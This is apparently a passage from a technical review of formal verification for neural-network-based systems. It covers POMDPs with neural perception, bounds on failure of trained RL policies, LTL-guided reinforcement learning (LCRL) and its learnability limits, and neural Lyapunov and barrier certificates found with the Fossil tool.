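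With β = 0.6, value iteration took 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds. It ended with 4,096 regions for each of the first car's two possible parking choices. The grid was a favourable case because its boundaries are at whole numbers and the cars move by 0.5, so every new boundary is at a multiple of 0.5. The slanted boundaries of a real network would not line up like this, so each round could cut the regions into smaller pieces.

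Discounting also affected the strategy. In one part of the square, where the first car could not avoid a crash, it delayed the crash because a later penalty counts for less.

A more basic limitation is that both agents can base their choices on the full state, including exact positions. The network affects the rules and rewards but does not restrict what the agents can observe. A car that knows its exact coordinates, for example, does not need a network to work out which cell it is in.

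### Acting on percepts alone

*Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) removes this assumption for a single agent. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state. It has only its percept and local state, from which it maintains a belief, a probability distribution over where it might be. Suppose the corridor robot has no opponent and is equally likely to be at 0.5 or 1.5. If it advances one metre and its percept is "dock", it started at 1.5; if its percept is "corridor", it started at 0.5 and is now at 1.5.

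The value of a belief is the highest average that any plan achieves under it. Suppose plan A earns 80 if the agent is in the left region and nothing if it is in the right one, while plan B earns 30 in either. An agent that considers both regions equally likely should choose A, which earns 40 on average. If it could see the region, it would choose A on the left and B on the right and average 55. Each plan needs only one number per polytope.

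Exact value iteration can produce too many plans to be practical. In a parking example with five actions and 32 combinations of percept and local state, two rounds can produce more than 10²³ plans. Yan and colleagues therefore adapt heuristic search value iteration (HSVI). Their version keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value, explores likely beliefs where the bounds are far apart, and tightens both there. Like interval iteration, it stops when the gap between the bounds is small enough, in this case at the initial belief.

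The initial belief can be a few exact points or a uniform distribution over a region. These are some of the results:

| Study | Initial belief | Polytopes stored | Time | Bounds on value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, 4 × 4, one obstacle | 5 points | 47,719 | 42 s | 2,047.999 to 2,048.000 |
| Parking, 4 × 4, one obstacle | 1 region | 35,751 | 80 s | 2,047.999 to 2,048.000 |
| Parking, 8 × 8, four obstacles | 5 points | 547,753 | 1,337 s | 343.597 (both) |
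| Parking, 8 × 8, four obstacles | 1 region | 550,685 | 2,075 s | 343.596 to 343.597 |
| Aircraft, 3 actions | 5 points | 278,447 | 476 s | −1.24 to 0 |
| Aircraft, 3 actions | 6 points | 868,257 | 1,467 s | −0.25 to 0 |
| Aircraft, 15 actions | 1 region | 21,102 | 2,419 s | −0.61 to 0 |

The parking networks had one hidden layer, with 14 neurons for the small square and 15 for the large one. The preimages of the small-square network formed 62 polygons, which value iteration turned into tens of thousands of pieces across all the stored plans. The larger square required 11 to 15 times as many polytopes and took about 30 times as long to run.

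The car receives a reward of 1,000 for every step in which the network locates it in the parking spot, so with β = 0.8 a car that stays there forever receives a discounted total of 5,000. The value 2,048 is 5,000 × 0.8⁴, which corresponds to arriving after four moves, and 343.6 corresponds to arriving after twelve.

An optimal strategy may still be unsafe. When the penalty for hitting the obstacle was 1,000, the computed strategy allowed a possible collision because a shorter route could make up for the penalty. Arriving after two moves instead of four adds 1,152 to the reward, while a collision on the first move subtracts only 800 after discounting. When Yan and colleagues raised the penalty to 5,000, all the paths they generated avoided the obstacle. The designer has to choose the penalty, then check that the resulting strategy is safe.

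Another weakness of starting from exact points is that the car may not start exactly there. When Yan and colleagues shifted the starting points, the region-based lower bounds were never worse than the point-based ones. SARSOP, a fast solver for finite POMDPs, took less time than their point-based method, but its lower bounds were no better for small shifts and depended on how many moves the finite model covered.

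### Avoiding another aircraft

The aircraft study models a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. The system uses nine networks with 16 hidden neurons each and picks one according to the previous advisory. Each network takes as input the other aircraft's relative altitude, the pilot's own climb rate and the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated horizontally. The other aircraft climbs at a constant rate. If the two are within 100 feet vertically during the last second, the penalty is 1,000.

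In the version with 15 actions, the computed strategies followed the advisories at most a third of the time. Yan and colleagues explain that many different accelerations avoid the collision equally well, so the low rate does not mean that the advice was bad. It does mean that the study evaluates a pilot who uses the advisories as clues about the aircraft's position, rather than certifying the advice itself.

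The value bounds also have to be converted into bounds on collision probability. With β = 0.75 and steps of one second, a collision after ten seconds incurs a discounted penalty of at least 56, but one after 20 seconds may incur only about 3. A lower bound of −1.24 therefore limits the probability of a collision within ten seconds to about 2%, but within 20 seconds only to about 39%. Discounting is hard to avoid because the undiscounted problem is undecidable even for finite POMDPs. Seven of the eight aircraft runs also ended with a gap wider than the stated accuracy of 0.1.

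The method depends on the aircraft moving only vertically. Yan and colleagues note that the equations for horizontal collision avoidance are non-linear and would turn the polytopes into shapes the program cannot represent.

### An opponent with full information

In a game where neither player sees the full state, each must consider what the other believes, what the other thinks it believes, and so on. In *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) avoid this by giving one player full information. That player can reconstruct the other's belief, so neither has to consider further levels. This suits worst-case analysis, though it may give a player such as a pedestrian knowledge that no real pedestrian has. The method also assumes that the game has a well-defined value, which is not guaranteed when there are infinitely many states.

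Yan and colleagues studied a pursuit-evasion game in which the pursuer uses a neural network to identify which of nine cells it is in, while the evader sees everything. They trained two networks, one deliberately less accurate. With the less accurate network, the pursuer repeatedly mistook its cell and moved the wrong way. The evader exploited these errors, and the pursuer did considerably worse. Comparing networks by the game's outcome is more informative than comparing their accuracy, because an error matters only if it leads to a worse decision.

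The second game is the crossing scenario mentioned earlier, with a fully informed pedestrian. The car's network, trained on real traffic data, takes two successive positions of the pedestrian as input and classifies the pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. Its preimages show that it usually classifies a pedestrian who stands still as unlikely to cross. The analysis therefore has to cover a pedestrian who stands still until the car is close and then steps out.

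The bounds give the value of a game, but the players also need a way to choose their moves. *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024) proves that strategies computed from the bounds during play come within ε of the best worst-case result. According to Kwiatkowska, the player with the network solves one linear program per move to do this.

### Coordinates instead of pictures

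The inputs to all these perception networks are a few numbers already in the modelled state: two for the parked car, three for the aircraft and four for the pedestrian. A camera network's input is an image, so to include one, the modeller would need a function that gives the image for every state. The state would also have to include anything that changes the image, such as light and rain. If the function leaves out rain, the computed regions may be correct only when the lens is dry.

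The models also require that a given state always produce the same percept. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave more general, probabilistic perception to future work.

Larger networks would be a problem even without image inputs. With two inputs, a single layer of 14 hidden neurons can divide the input space into at most 106 regions on which the network is linear. With four inputs and 64 neurons, the maximum is 679,121, and value iteration can subdivide these regions further. Approximate preimages could reduce the number of regions, but the model would then have to allow for more than one percept wherever the approximation doesn't determine which is correct.

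### How often a trained policy fails

In the second kind of model, a network chooses the actions. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) bounds the probability that an already trained reinforcement learning policy fails within k steps. The policy reads the exact state and returns a probability for each action. The environment responds deterministically, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The model does not include perception errors.

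Their method groups states into regions and builds an interval MDP:

1. Take a region of states, beginning with the possible starting states.
2. Find the lowest and highest score that the network gives each action anywhere in the region. An optimisation program does this, using whole-number variables to record which ReLU neurons are on.
3. Convert the scores into a range of probabilities for each action.
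4. If any range is wider than a chosen threshold, cut the region in two and go back to step 2 for each part.
5. For each action, compute a region that contains every possible next state, and continue from there until k steps are complete.

An extension of PRISM then finds the highest failure probability that the intervals allow. This is an upper bound for every starting state.

Suppose that, across a region, the score for braking ranges from 0 to 2 and the score for accelerating from −1 to 1. The policy turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e raised to each score by the sum of these terms. The probability of braking is highest, at 95%, when braking scores 2 and accelerating scores −1. It is lowest, at 27%, when braking scores 0 and accelerating scores 1. The range is 68 points wide, so a threshold of 50 points would require splitting the region.

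For the upper bound, the formula printed in the paper uses 1 minus each rival's lowest score, whereas this calculation uses the lowest score itself. In the example, the printed formula gives an upper bound of 50%, although the policy may brake with probability 95%. The formula may be a misprint, but if the program used it too, the reported bounds would not be safe.

Bacci and Parker tested policies for three tasks, each with two hidden layers. The layers had 32 neurons each for keeping a ball bouncing, and 64 each for following another car and for balancing a pendulum. "Merging" means that the program reuses an earlier region when it contains the new one:

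| Task | Steps | Region shape | Merging | Regions | Bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, narrow range of starts | 20 | Rectangles | Yes | 411 | 0 | 1 min |
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | Rectangles | Yes | 7,796 | 63% | 30 min |
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | Rectangles | No | 23,337 | 0.6% | 91 min |
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | Octagons | Yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 min |
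| Car following | 7 | Octagons | Yes | 6,394 | 7.8% | 60 min |
| Car following | 7 | Octagons | No | 16,899 | 3.1% | 152 min |
| Pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | Yes | 14,726 | 5.7% | 71 min |

In the ball example, the bound depended heavily on the shape of the regions. It was 63% with merged rectangles, but with octagons the program proved that the same policy never fails within 20 steps. More flexible shapes did not always help. For car following, general polygons fitted to the policy gave a bound of 47% with merging, probably because they grouped together large areas, some of which overlapped the unsafe states.

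If the system is already a finite MDP, its states don't need to be grouped. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) builds the Markov chain that a particular policy produces. This avoids the error from grouping states, but it requires a finite model.

The number of steps is the main restriction on Bacci and Parker's results. The horizons in the table were typically the longest they could check within three hours. For car following, one starting state puts the rear car 3 metres behind the front car and closing at 4 metres per second. The rear car can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, so even with full braking it will crash after about 0.84 seconds. The 3.1% bound covers this state, so it can be correct only if all seven steps last less than 0.84 seconds in total.

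## Reinforcement learning from temporal logic specifications

Bacci and Parker check a policy after training. Abate's group has also built the requirement into the training itself, by rewarding the agent for satisfying a temporal logic formula. The agent starts without the MDP's probabilities.

Normally a designer writes the rewards by hand and, as in the parking study, enough extra reward can outweigh the penalty for a collision. A higher penalty helps only until a longer run offers more reward. Suppose a robot must visit A and B again and again and never enter C. In LTL, this requirement involves no such trade:

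GF A ∧ GF B ∧ G ¬C

"GF A" means that at every moment another visit to A still lies ahead, so the robot visits A infinitely often.

### From a formula to a reward

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018), in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method, LCRL, that turns such a formula into rewards automatically:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels of the places the robot visits.
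2. Run the automaton alongside the MDP, as model checkers do for LTL. The agent's state is now a pair: where the robot is, and which state the automaton is in.
3. Pay a reward when the automaton enters an accepting state that it still needs to visit.
4. Let a standard learning algorithm maximise the rewards.

The automaton is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA). A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite run if it visits accepting states infinitely often. Some formulas require a guess about the future. For "eventually stay in A forever", the automaton has to guess when the robot has entered A for good, then check that it never leaves. An LDBA confines such guesses to its first part, and the agent makes them as extra actions. After a wrong guess, the agent receives no further reward.

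The A and B requirement needs no guess, and three states are enough:

| Automaton state | On reading A | On reading B | On reading C | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A is next | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2: B is next | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3: failed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The run must visit both state 1 and state 2 infinitely often. LCRL keeps a list of the accepting sets it still has to see, here {1} and {2}. Entering a listed set earns a reward and removes that set from the list. When the last one goes, the list fills up again, except for the set just visited. A short run looks like this:

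| Move | Label | Automaton state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | A | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | none | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | B | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | C | 3 | 0, now and forever |

The robot gets the first reward without earning it, because the automaton starts in an accepting state, but this happens only once. After that, the robot is rewarded only for alternating between A and B, not for waiting at A.

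The learning algorithm is Q-learning. It stores a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, and after each move to a new state s′ with reward R it updates that number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + μ [R + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate μ sets the size of the correction, and γ is the discount factor. If both are 0.9 and all values start at 0, a move that earns a reward of 1 gets the value 0.9. The next time the robot makes the move before it, that earlier move gets 0.729. The values spread backwards until the robot can follow them from anywhere.

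Hasanbeig and colleagues tested LCRL on this requirement in a 5 by 5 grid. An earlier method by Dorsa Sadigh and others used a Rabin automaton, which has a more complicated acceptance rule. That method needed 150 combined states and 600 iterations. LCRL found the same paths with 75 states and 50 iterations.

### When maximum reward means maximum probability

LCRL's central theorem states that, if some policy for the MDP has a nonzero probability of satisfying the formula, the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest probability of satisfying it. The proof in the 2018 paper allows any discount factor, but *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) requires one that is "properly tuned".

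No constant discount factor works in every case. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the frequency of rewards is irrelevant to such a requirement. Succeeding every ten steps for certain is better than succeeding at every step with probability one half. Suppose one route leads to a place where A and B are adjacent, so the robot earns a reward of 1 at each step, but half the time it falls into C on the way. A second route is safe but leads to a place where A and B are ten steps apart. At γ = 0.9, the expected discounted reward, excluding the unearned first reward, is 4.5 for the risky route and 0.54 for the safe one. For any constant γ, the risky route's value is at least five times the safe route's.

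Discounting only when the robot earns a reward removes the penalty for waiting. The 2019 paper mentions this option but lists a constant discount factor of 0.9 for its experiments. Hahn and colleagues also avoid the penalty by turning the requirement into a problem of reaching a target, where each accepting step has a small probability of ending the run in success. They also show that learning with rewards taken directly from a Rabin automaton, as in Sadigh's method, can fail to find the best policy.

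Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, generalise a reward scheme that Bozkurt and others published in 2019. In its simplest form, the agent earns U at each accepting state and discounts by 1 − U there and by γ elsewhere. If every step is accepting, the total is U + U(1 − U) + U(1 − U)² + … = 1. A run that never reaches an accepting state gets 0, so the expected reward approximates the probability of satisfying the formula. Shao and Kwiatkowska prove that, for some U and γ, the policy that maximises the expected reward also maximises this probability.

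The total reward should be close to 0 for runs that eventually fail and close to 1 for runs that succeed forever. A run that passes ten accepting states and then fails still collects 1 − (1 − U)¹⁰, which is 65% of the full reward for U = 0.1 and 10% for U = 0.01. But with a smaller U, discounting between accepting states reduces the reward of successful runs more. With U = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, a run that succeeds forever but reaches an accepting state only every ten steps has a value of 0.10 instead of 1. Increasing γ to 0.9999 raises its value to 0.92.

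Shao and Kwiatkowska suggest setting U to 1/C, where C is the expected number of accepting states on the way to a dead end. This is not always small enough. With ten such states, U is 0.1 and the dead end is worth 0.65, more than a policy that succeeds half the time. How small U must be also depends on how far apart the best policies are, which a learner does not know in advance. Their counter helps by starting with small rewards and raising them with each accepting state visited. With ten levels, it reduces the value of the same dead end to 0.37.

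They tested the schemes on a small grid where easy early rewards lead to a dead end. Their own method converged fastest, those of Hahn and Bozkurt converged more slowly, and a later version of LCRL's reward did not converge.

### Results on grids, games and a Mars map

The largest grid in the LCRL papers has 1,600 squares, and the robot moves as intended 85% of the time. LCRL ran for 400,000 iterations, and its estimate of the probability of success matched PRISM's. In a version of Pacman with more than 80,000 states, LCRL found a stable winning policy after almost 80,000 games, while ordinary Q-learning with a reward for winning did not find one.

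In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a character must fetch a key and take it to a door. DQN, which learns only from the screen and the score, averaged zero points. Hasanbeig and colleagues solved the first room in 10,000 episodes with LCRL. The comparison favours LCRL, because they had reduced the screen to about 700,000 discrete states and supplied a formula that refers to the key, the door and a moving skull.

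For continuous states, LCRL replaces the table of Q values with one small neural network per automaton state. The test was a simulated rover on a map of two Martian canyons. It had to reach particular sites and avoid unsafe ground:

| Canyon | Method | Samples | Success in 100 trials | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melas | LCRL with networks | 7,168 | 99% | 96 s |
| Melas | Cells of 0.4 km | 27,886 | 99% | 1,732 s |
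| Melas | Fitted value iteration | 40,000 | 98% | 4 s |
| Coprates | LCRL with networks | 2,680 | 98% | 166 s |
| Coprates | Cells of 0.4 km | 8,040 | 98% | 3,666 s |
| Coprates | Fitted value iteration | 25,000 | 97% | 2 s |

Fitted value iteration was by far the fastest, but it needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state. LCRL needs fewer samples. The success rates are too close to show which method is more reliable, and 99 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 95%. The theoretical guarantee covers only finite MDPs, so it does not extend to the neural networks. In 2022 Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate released the method as a software tool, also called LCRL, which supports discrete and continuous problems.

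A separate weakness is that LCRL's estimate of the success probability, which the 2019 paper calls a certificate, can be too high. LCRL counts how often each action led to each state and runs value iteration on the resulting frequencies, starting every state at 1 unless the automaton has already failed. If the robot can stand still safely, the value of its state stays at 1, as with the "wait" action in the PRISM example, even though a robot that stands still never visits A and B. The match with PRISM shows that this did not happen on the grid, but the method does not rule it out. Checking the finished policy with PRISM, as Shao and Kwiatkowska do, avoids the problem when the true MDP is known.

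### Staying safe while learning

LCRL's theorem covers only the policy that the agent reaches in the limit, not the agent's behaviour while learning, which is often unsafe. Q-learning is certain to converge only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the actions that lead into C. Those actions may destroy a real robot, though they are harmless in a simulator.

Shielding places a filter between the agent and the environment. Before learning starts, a program treats safety as a game against a worst-case environment and computes which actions keep the agent in states from which it can always stay safe. The shield replaces any other action the agent picks. Hasanbeig and colleagues note that the original 2017 version assumes a deterministic system and must stay switched on after training. A later version for MDPs requires the agent to build a model of the probabilities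 first. Both versions' guarantees depend on a correct model of everything that affects safety, though not of the rest of the task.

Cautious reinforcement learning, which Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening published in 2020, assumes only that the agent can see which nearby states are unsafe and starts with a rough belief about what its actions do. The agent updates this belief as it moves, estimates the risk of reaching an unsafe state within the next few steps, and excludes actions whose risk is too high. The protection is weakest at the start, when the agent has little experience and the estimates depend most on the initial belief.

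### Learning the automaton

DeepSynth, by Hasanbeig, Abate and others, is for tasks where nobody can write the formula. It records the sequences of labels the agent encounters, such as ladder, key and door, and searches for a small automaton that fits them. The automaton divides the task into stages, and the agent gets an extra reward for reaching a new stage. This helps in games like *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the game's own rewards are too rare to guide random exploration.

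An automaton learned from traces describes what has happened and does not specify a goal. It can show that the agent picks up the key before the door opens, but the goal of opening the door still comes from the game's score. DeepSynth therefore helps with exploration and does not replace a specification.

### Why no number of trials is enough

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask how many trials an agent needs before its policy is probably close to the best. They use a standard definition, which requires the agent to come within ε of the best success probability with confidence 1 − δ, for any error ε and any risk δ. The number of trials must be enough for every MDP with a given number of states and actions, and may grow only polynomially with those numbers, 1/ε and 1/δ.

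They prove that this is possible only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. "A holds for the first two steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal", "never enter C" and the A and B requirement do not.

Their counterexample has two possible worlds. The agent starts in state g and wants to reach h. In the first world, action 1 leads to h with probability p and action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p. In the second world, the actions are swapped. Otherwise the agent stays in g. The right action succeeds with probability 1 in the long run and the wrong one never does. Until the agent has left g at least once, it has no information about which world it is in and can only guess. The number of trials N must therefore satisfy:

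N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, this is 22 trials if p is 0.1, 2,302 if p is 0.001 and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent does not know p, no number of trials chosen in advance is guaranteed to be enough. Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and confirmed that the algorithms needed more samples when p was smaller.

The result is consistent with the LCRL theorem, which concerns the limit of infinitely many trials. However, it means that one cannot conclude from the theorem that a policy trained for a million steps is nearly optimal.

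### Extra assumptions and deadlines

Knowing more about the MDP can solve this problem. If the agent knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, then 2,302 trials are enough in the example. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm, co-invented by Kwiatkowska and Parker, that gives a guarantee of this kind. Assuming a minimum probability is reasonable for a game with known dice, but much harder to justify for a road, where the rarest events may be the most dangerous and a lower limit on their probability is a guess.

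Shao and Kwiatkowska also assume that the number of states and the smallest transition probability are known, and use them to choose U and γ. Their guarantee still holds only in the limit, because it depends on the convergence of Q-learning. To speed up learning in practice, their algorithm also computes, after each real move, what would have happened if the automaton had been in each of its other states. If a robot steps onto B when it should visit A next, it also learns what that move is worth when it should visit B next. This needs no extra trials because the automaton is known, even though the MDP is not.

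On an 8 by 8 frozen lake, where the agent moves as intended only a third of the time, this technique found the best policy after about 150,000 steps. The three earlier methods had barely started to converge after 1.2 million. In a larger office world, the technique cut the time to convergence from 97 seconds to 28, although each step took longer to compute.

Another way to avoid the impossibility result is to change the objective. Yang and colleagues conjecture that, for fixed values of U and γ, the discounted versions of LTL are learnable from a limited number of samples. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing, so the agent can ignore the distant future that makes the original problem impossible. But the guarantee then covers the discounted reward, and how closely this matches the formula depends on the unknown MDP. Other work, including *Average Reward Reinforcement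 Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), uses long-run averages instead of discounting.

Adding a deadline also makes a goal learnable in Yang's sense, as in "reach the goal within 100 steps". *About Time* (2025), to which Kwiatkowska and Parker contributed, makes such timing part of the reward. A reward machine is an automaton that gives rewards as it changes state, and a timed reward machine adds clocks. It could reward a courier robot only if the robot delivers a parcel between five and ten minutes after collection. Time can advance in ticks or continuously, and the agent can learn to wait deliberately. Timing alone does not make every task learnable, since a timed reward machine can also describe a task that never ends.

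### Errors in the formula

Specifying a task in temporal logic removes one source of misspecified rewards, because the designer no longer has to decide how many visits to A are worth one crash. Most of the other sources remain as possible errors in the formula and the labels.

The *Montezuma's Revenge* formula covers the key, the door and the skull, but not falls, which also make the character lose a life. Hasanbeig and colleagues left falls out deliberately because they expected the agent to learn that falling doesn't help. The agent is likely to learn this in a game where a fall delays the only source of reward. A robot that can fall and still finish its task would have no incentive to avoid falling.

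A clause may also not mean what it seems to. Several of the LCRL formulas express safety as G(unsafe → G unsafe), or "once unsafe, always unsafe". A robot that drives into a crater and stays there satisfies this clause. The clause rules out unsafe states only when combined with another that requires the robot to reach a safe target and remain there. The 2018 Pacman formula used the same pattern for being caught by a ghost, and the 2019 version replaced it with the plainer "never caught".

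A more serious problem occurs when the agent cannot satisfy the formula. LCRL then guarantees the policy "closest" to satisfying it, measured by the number of accepting sets visited. Suppose a locked door makes B unreachable. The robot earns its reward for visiting A, and after that every action has zero value, including entering C. The formula has failed either way, so the reward does not discourage the robot from entering C. A designer who wants the robot to avoid C even when the task is impossible has to make that a separate requirement, for example with a shield.

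The labels can be wrong even if the formula is right. On the Mars map, "unsafe" means very high ground. A high plateau may be safe for a rover and a steep slope at low altitude may not, but the policy learns to avoid the plateau and not the slope. The formula is at least short enough to read, and a designer can run the automaton on sample journeys before training begins. This will catch a badly written clause, but it will catch a missing clause, such as one against falling, only if someone includes a journey that ends in a fall.

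## Neural networks as proofs that a controller is safe or stable

Many controllers work with continuous speeds and angles, which LCRL's guarantee does not cover. Control engineers have long based proofs about such systems on a certificate, a function that gives every state a number and whose value changes in a known direction as the system moves. Abate describes a "neural proof" as a proof rule, which lists conditions that imply the requirement, together with a neural network that meets those conditions. Each condition concerns a single state and what happens immediately after it, so nobody has to compute whole trajectories or build a finite model.

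### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A Lyapunov function proves stability, meaning that the system settles at an equilibrium. It behaves like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction, which keeps falling until the pendulum hangs still. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, give three conditions for a system that moves according to ẋ = f(x) and has its equilibrium at x*:

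V(x*) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other x in the region

V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 for every other x in the region

V̇ is the rate at which V changes along a trajectory. Computing it takes only the equations of motion, not their solution.

A barrier function B proves that a system is safe if it is at most 0 at every starting state, above 0 at every unsafe state, and decreasing over time wherever it equals 0. For the system to become unsafe, B would have to rise through 0, which the last condition rules out. Suppose a car's distance x from the centre of its lane obeys ẋ = −x. The car starts within 1 metre of the centre, and 2 metres or more is unsafe. The function B = x² − 2 is at most −1 at the start and at least 2 in the unsafe region. Where B is 0, its rate of change is −2x², which is −4, so the car never reaches the unsafe region.

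### How a program finds a certificate

For most systems, nobody knows a suitable function in advance, so Abate's group uses a loop to find one. A learner trains a small network on sampled states, with a loss that penalises every sample where a condition fails. An SMT solver then searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition. If the solver finds one, the loop adds that state to the samples and resumes training.

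Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *Fossil 2.0*, use this system as an example, on a disc of radius 1 around the origin:

ẋ = y − x³, ẏ = −x

A run of the loop could go as follows:

1. The learner proposes V = x² + y². Its rate of change is −2x⁴, which is negative unless x is exactly 0. Random samples almost never have x = 0, so the candidate passes at every sample.
2. The solver returns the point (0, 0.5), where the rate is 0 and not negative.
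3. The learner trains again with this point included and proposes V = x² + y² − xy³/4.
4. The rate is now −2x⁴ + ¾x²y² − ¼y⁴ + ¼x³y³. The solver proves that this is negative everywhere in the disc except at the origin, and the loop ends.

The first candidate had a perfect training score and was still wrong. Only the final check proves anything, so poor training can waste time but cannot produce a false proof. Fossil rounds the network's weights before this check, so the solver examines exactly the function the user keeps. Because a single counterexample has little effect on training, Fossil also adds nearby points and points where the violation is worse to the training data.

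The user chooses the form of the network, and a poor choice can make success impossible. Edwards and colleagues ask for a quadratic function on the whole disc in their printed settings for this example, but no quadratic function meets the conditions there. For V = ax² + bxy + cy², the rate at x = 0 is by², so b must be negative. At y = 0 and close to the origin, the rate is then about −bx², which is positive. These settings can work only if the program accepts a weaker condition or leaves out a small area around the origin.

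### What Fossil 2.0 can prove

Fossil 2.0, the group's tool for this loop, covers seven properties:

| Property | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Stability | Trajectories from some region around the equilibrium converge to it |
| Region of attraction | Trajectories from a given set of starting states converge to it |
| Safety | No trajectory from the starting set ever enters the unsafe set |
| Stable while avoiding | Both convergence and safety |
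| Reach while avoiding | Every trajectory reaches a goal in finite time and is safe until then |
| Reach and stay while avoiding | Trajectories also end up inside a given final set for good |
| Reach, avoid and remain | The same, but the user specifies the goal as well as the final set |

A Lyapunov function on a disc does not prove that every trajectory starting in the disc converges, because a trajectory may leave the disc while the function's value is still decreasing. "Reach while avoiding" places no requirement on what happens after the system reaches the goal, so a vehicle could satisfy it and still crash after arriving.

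Fossil can also learn a controller along with the certificate. It inserts the controller into the equations and proves the property for the combined system. Adding a loss term that favours motion towards the origin raised the success rate on six control problems from 80% to 96.7%.

For the general framework, Edwards and colleagues ran each problem ten times from different random starting points. A run failed if it had found no certificate after 25 rounds, or 100 for properties that need two functions. These are some of the results, with times averaged over successful runs:

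| Property | State variables | Control inputs | Total time | Time spent training | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 3 | 0 | 2.2 s | 0.5 s | 100% |
| Region of attraction, starting set in separate pieces | 2 | 0 | 1.2 s | 0.02 s | 50% |
| Region of attraction | 3 | 3 | 39.1 s | 0.03 s | 100% |
| Safety | 8 | 0 | 52.0 s | 32.8 s | 70% |
| Safety | 3 | 1 | 11.9 s | 2.5 s | 90% |
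| Reach while avoiding | 3 | 1 | 16.1 s | 5.8 s | 80% |
| Reach, avoid and remain | 2 | 2 | 27.0 s | 9.9 s | 100% |

These are small systems. One of the listed problems has eight variables, and the rest have two or three. The certificate for the eight-variable system is a linear function, the simplest kind to check. The networks have at most 16 neurons in a layer, and almost all the learned controllers are linear. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that SMT solving for non-linear arithmetic does not generally scale well to higher dimensions. In the problem with three states and three inputs, the solver took more than 99% of the time.

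A run can fail even when the system is safe, either because no certificate of the chosen form exists or because training missed one. The solver Z3 handles only polynomials. The solver dReal also handles functions such as sines and exponentials, but it may return a false counterexample when a condition holds only narrowly, so the loop can continue forever even when the candidate is valid. For stability proofs with dReal, Fossil leaves out a tiny region around the equilibrium, so the proof covers convergence to that region rather than to the equilibrium itself.

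The most elaborate example in the tool paper is an inverted pendulum. In 50 seconds, Fossil found a linear controller and two functions which prove that every trajectory starting in a box of half-width 2 stays within a box of half-width 3, reaches one of half-width 0.1 and then remains within one of half-width 0.2. However, the model has two control inputs, and one of them changes the angle directly. A real motor can only change the angle by first changing the speed, so controlling a real pendulum is harder.

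### Certificates for random systems

When disturbances are random, V does not have to fall at every step, only on average. Take a system with the rule

x′ = 0.5x + w

where w is a new random number between −1 and 1 at each step, with all values equally likely. The target is the region where |x| is at most 1. For V = x², the average next value is 0.25x² + 1/3, because w averages 0 and w² averages 1/3. The expected fall is therefore 0.75x² − 1/3, which is at least 5/12 everywhere outside the target.

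This makes V a supermartingale while x stays outside the target, meaning that its expected next value is never above its present value. This can fail inside the target. For example, at x = 0, V rises from 0 to 1/3 on average. The two bounds below therefore apply only until x first enters the target.

The bound on time comes from a theorem that goes back to F. G. Foster's 1953 work on queues. If V is never negative and its expected fall is at least ε per step outside the target, the expected time to enter the target from x is at most V(x)/ε. The proof adds up the expected falls, which cannot total more than the starting value V(x) since V is never negative. From x = 4, the bound is 16 ÷ (5/12), or 38.4 steps.

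By Ville's inequality, the probability that a non-negative supermartingale starting at V₀ ever reaches a level c is at most V₀/c. For |x| to reach 10, V has to reach 100. The probability that this happens before x enters the target is therefore at most 16/100, or 0.16.

Both bounds are correct but very loose. From x = 4, the next state lies between 1 and 3, and |x| never exceeds 3 after that, so the true probability of reaching 10 is 0. The true expected time is about 2.8 steps. The calculation with x² uses only the mean and variance of w, so the same bounds hold for noise with the same mean and variance but occasional large values. A different function V, equal to 0 where |x| is at most 4 and 1 elsewhere, gives the exact probability because it starts at 0 and never rises. How much a certificate proves depends heavily on which valid function the learner finds.

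### Other ways to check a candidate

An SMT solver can handle x² because its expected value is a short formula, but the expected output of a neural network over random noise rarely has one. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić, none of them at Oxford, use a similar loop of learner and verifier but replace the solver. Their verifier lays a grid over the states, bounds the expected value at each grid point, and requires it to fall by enough to guarantee a fall at all the states in between.

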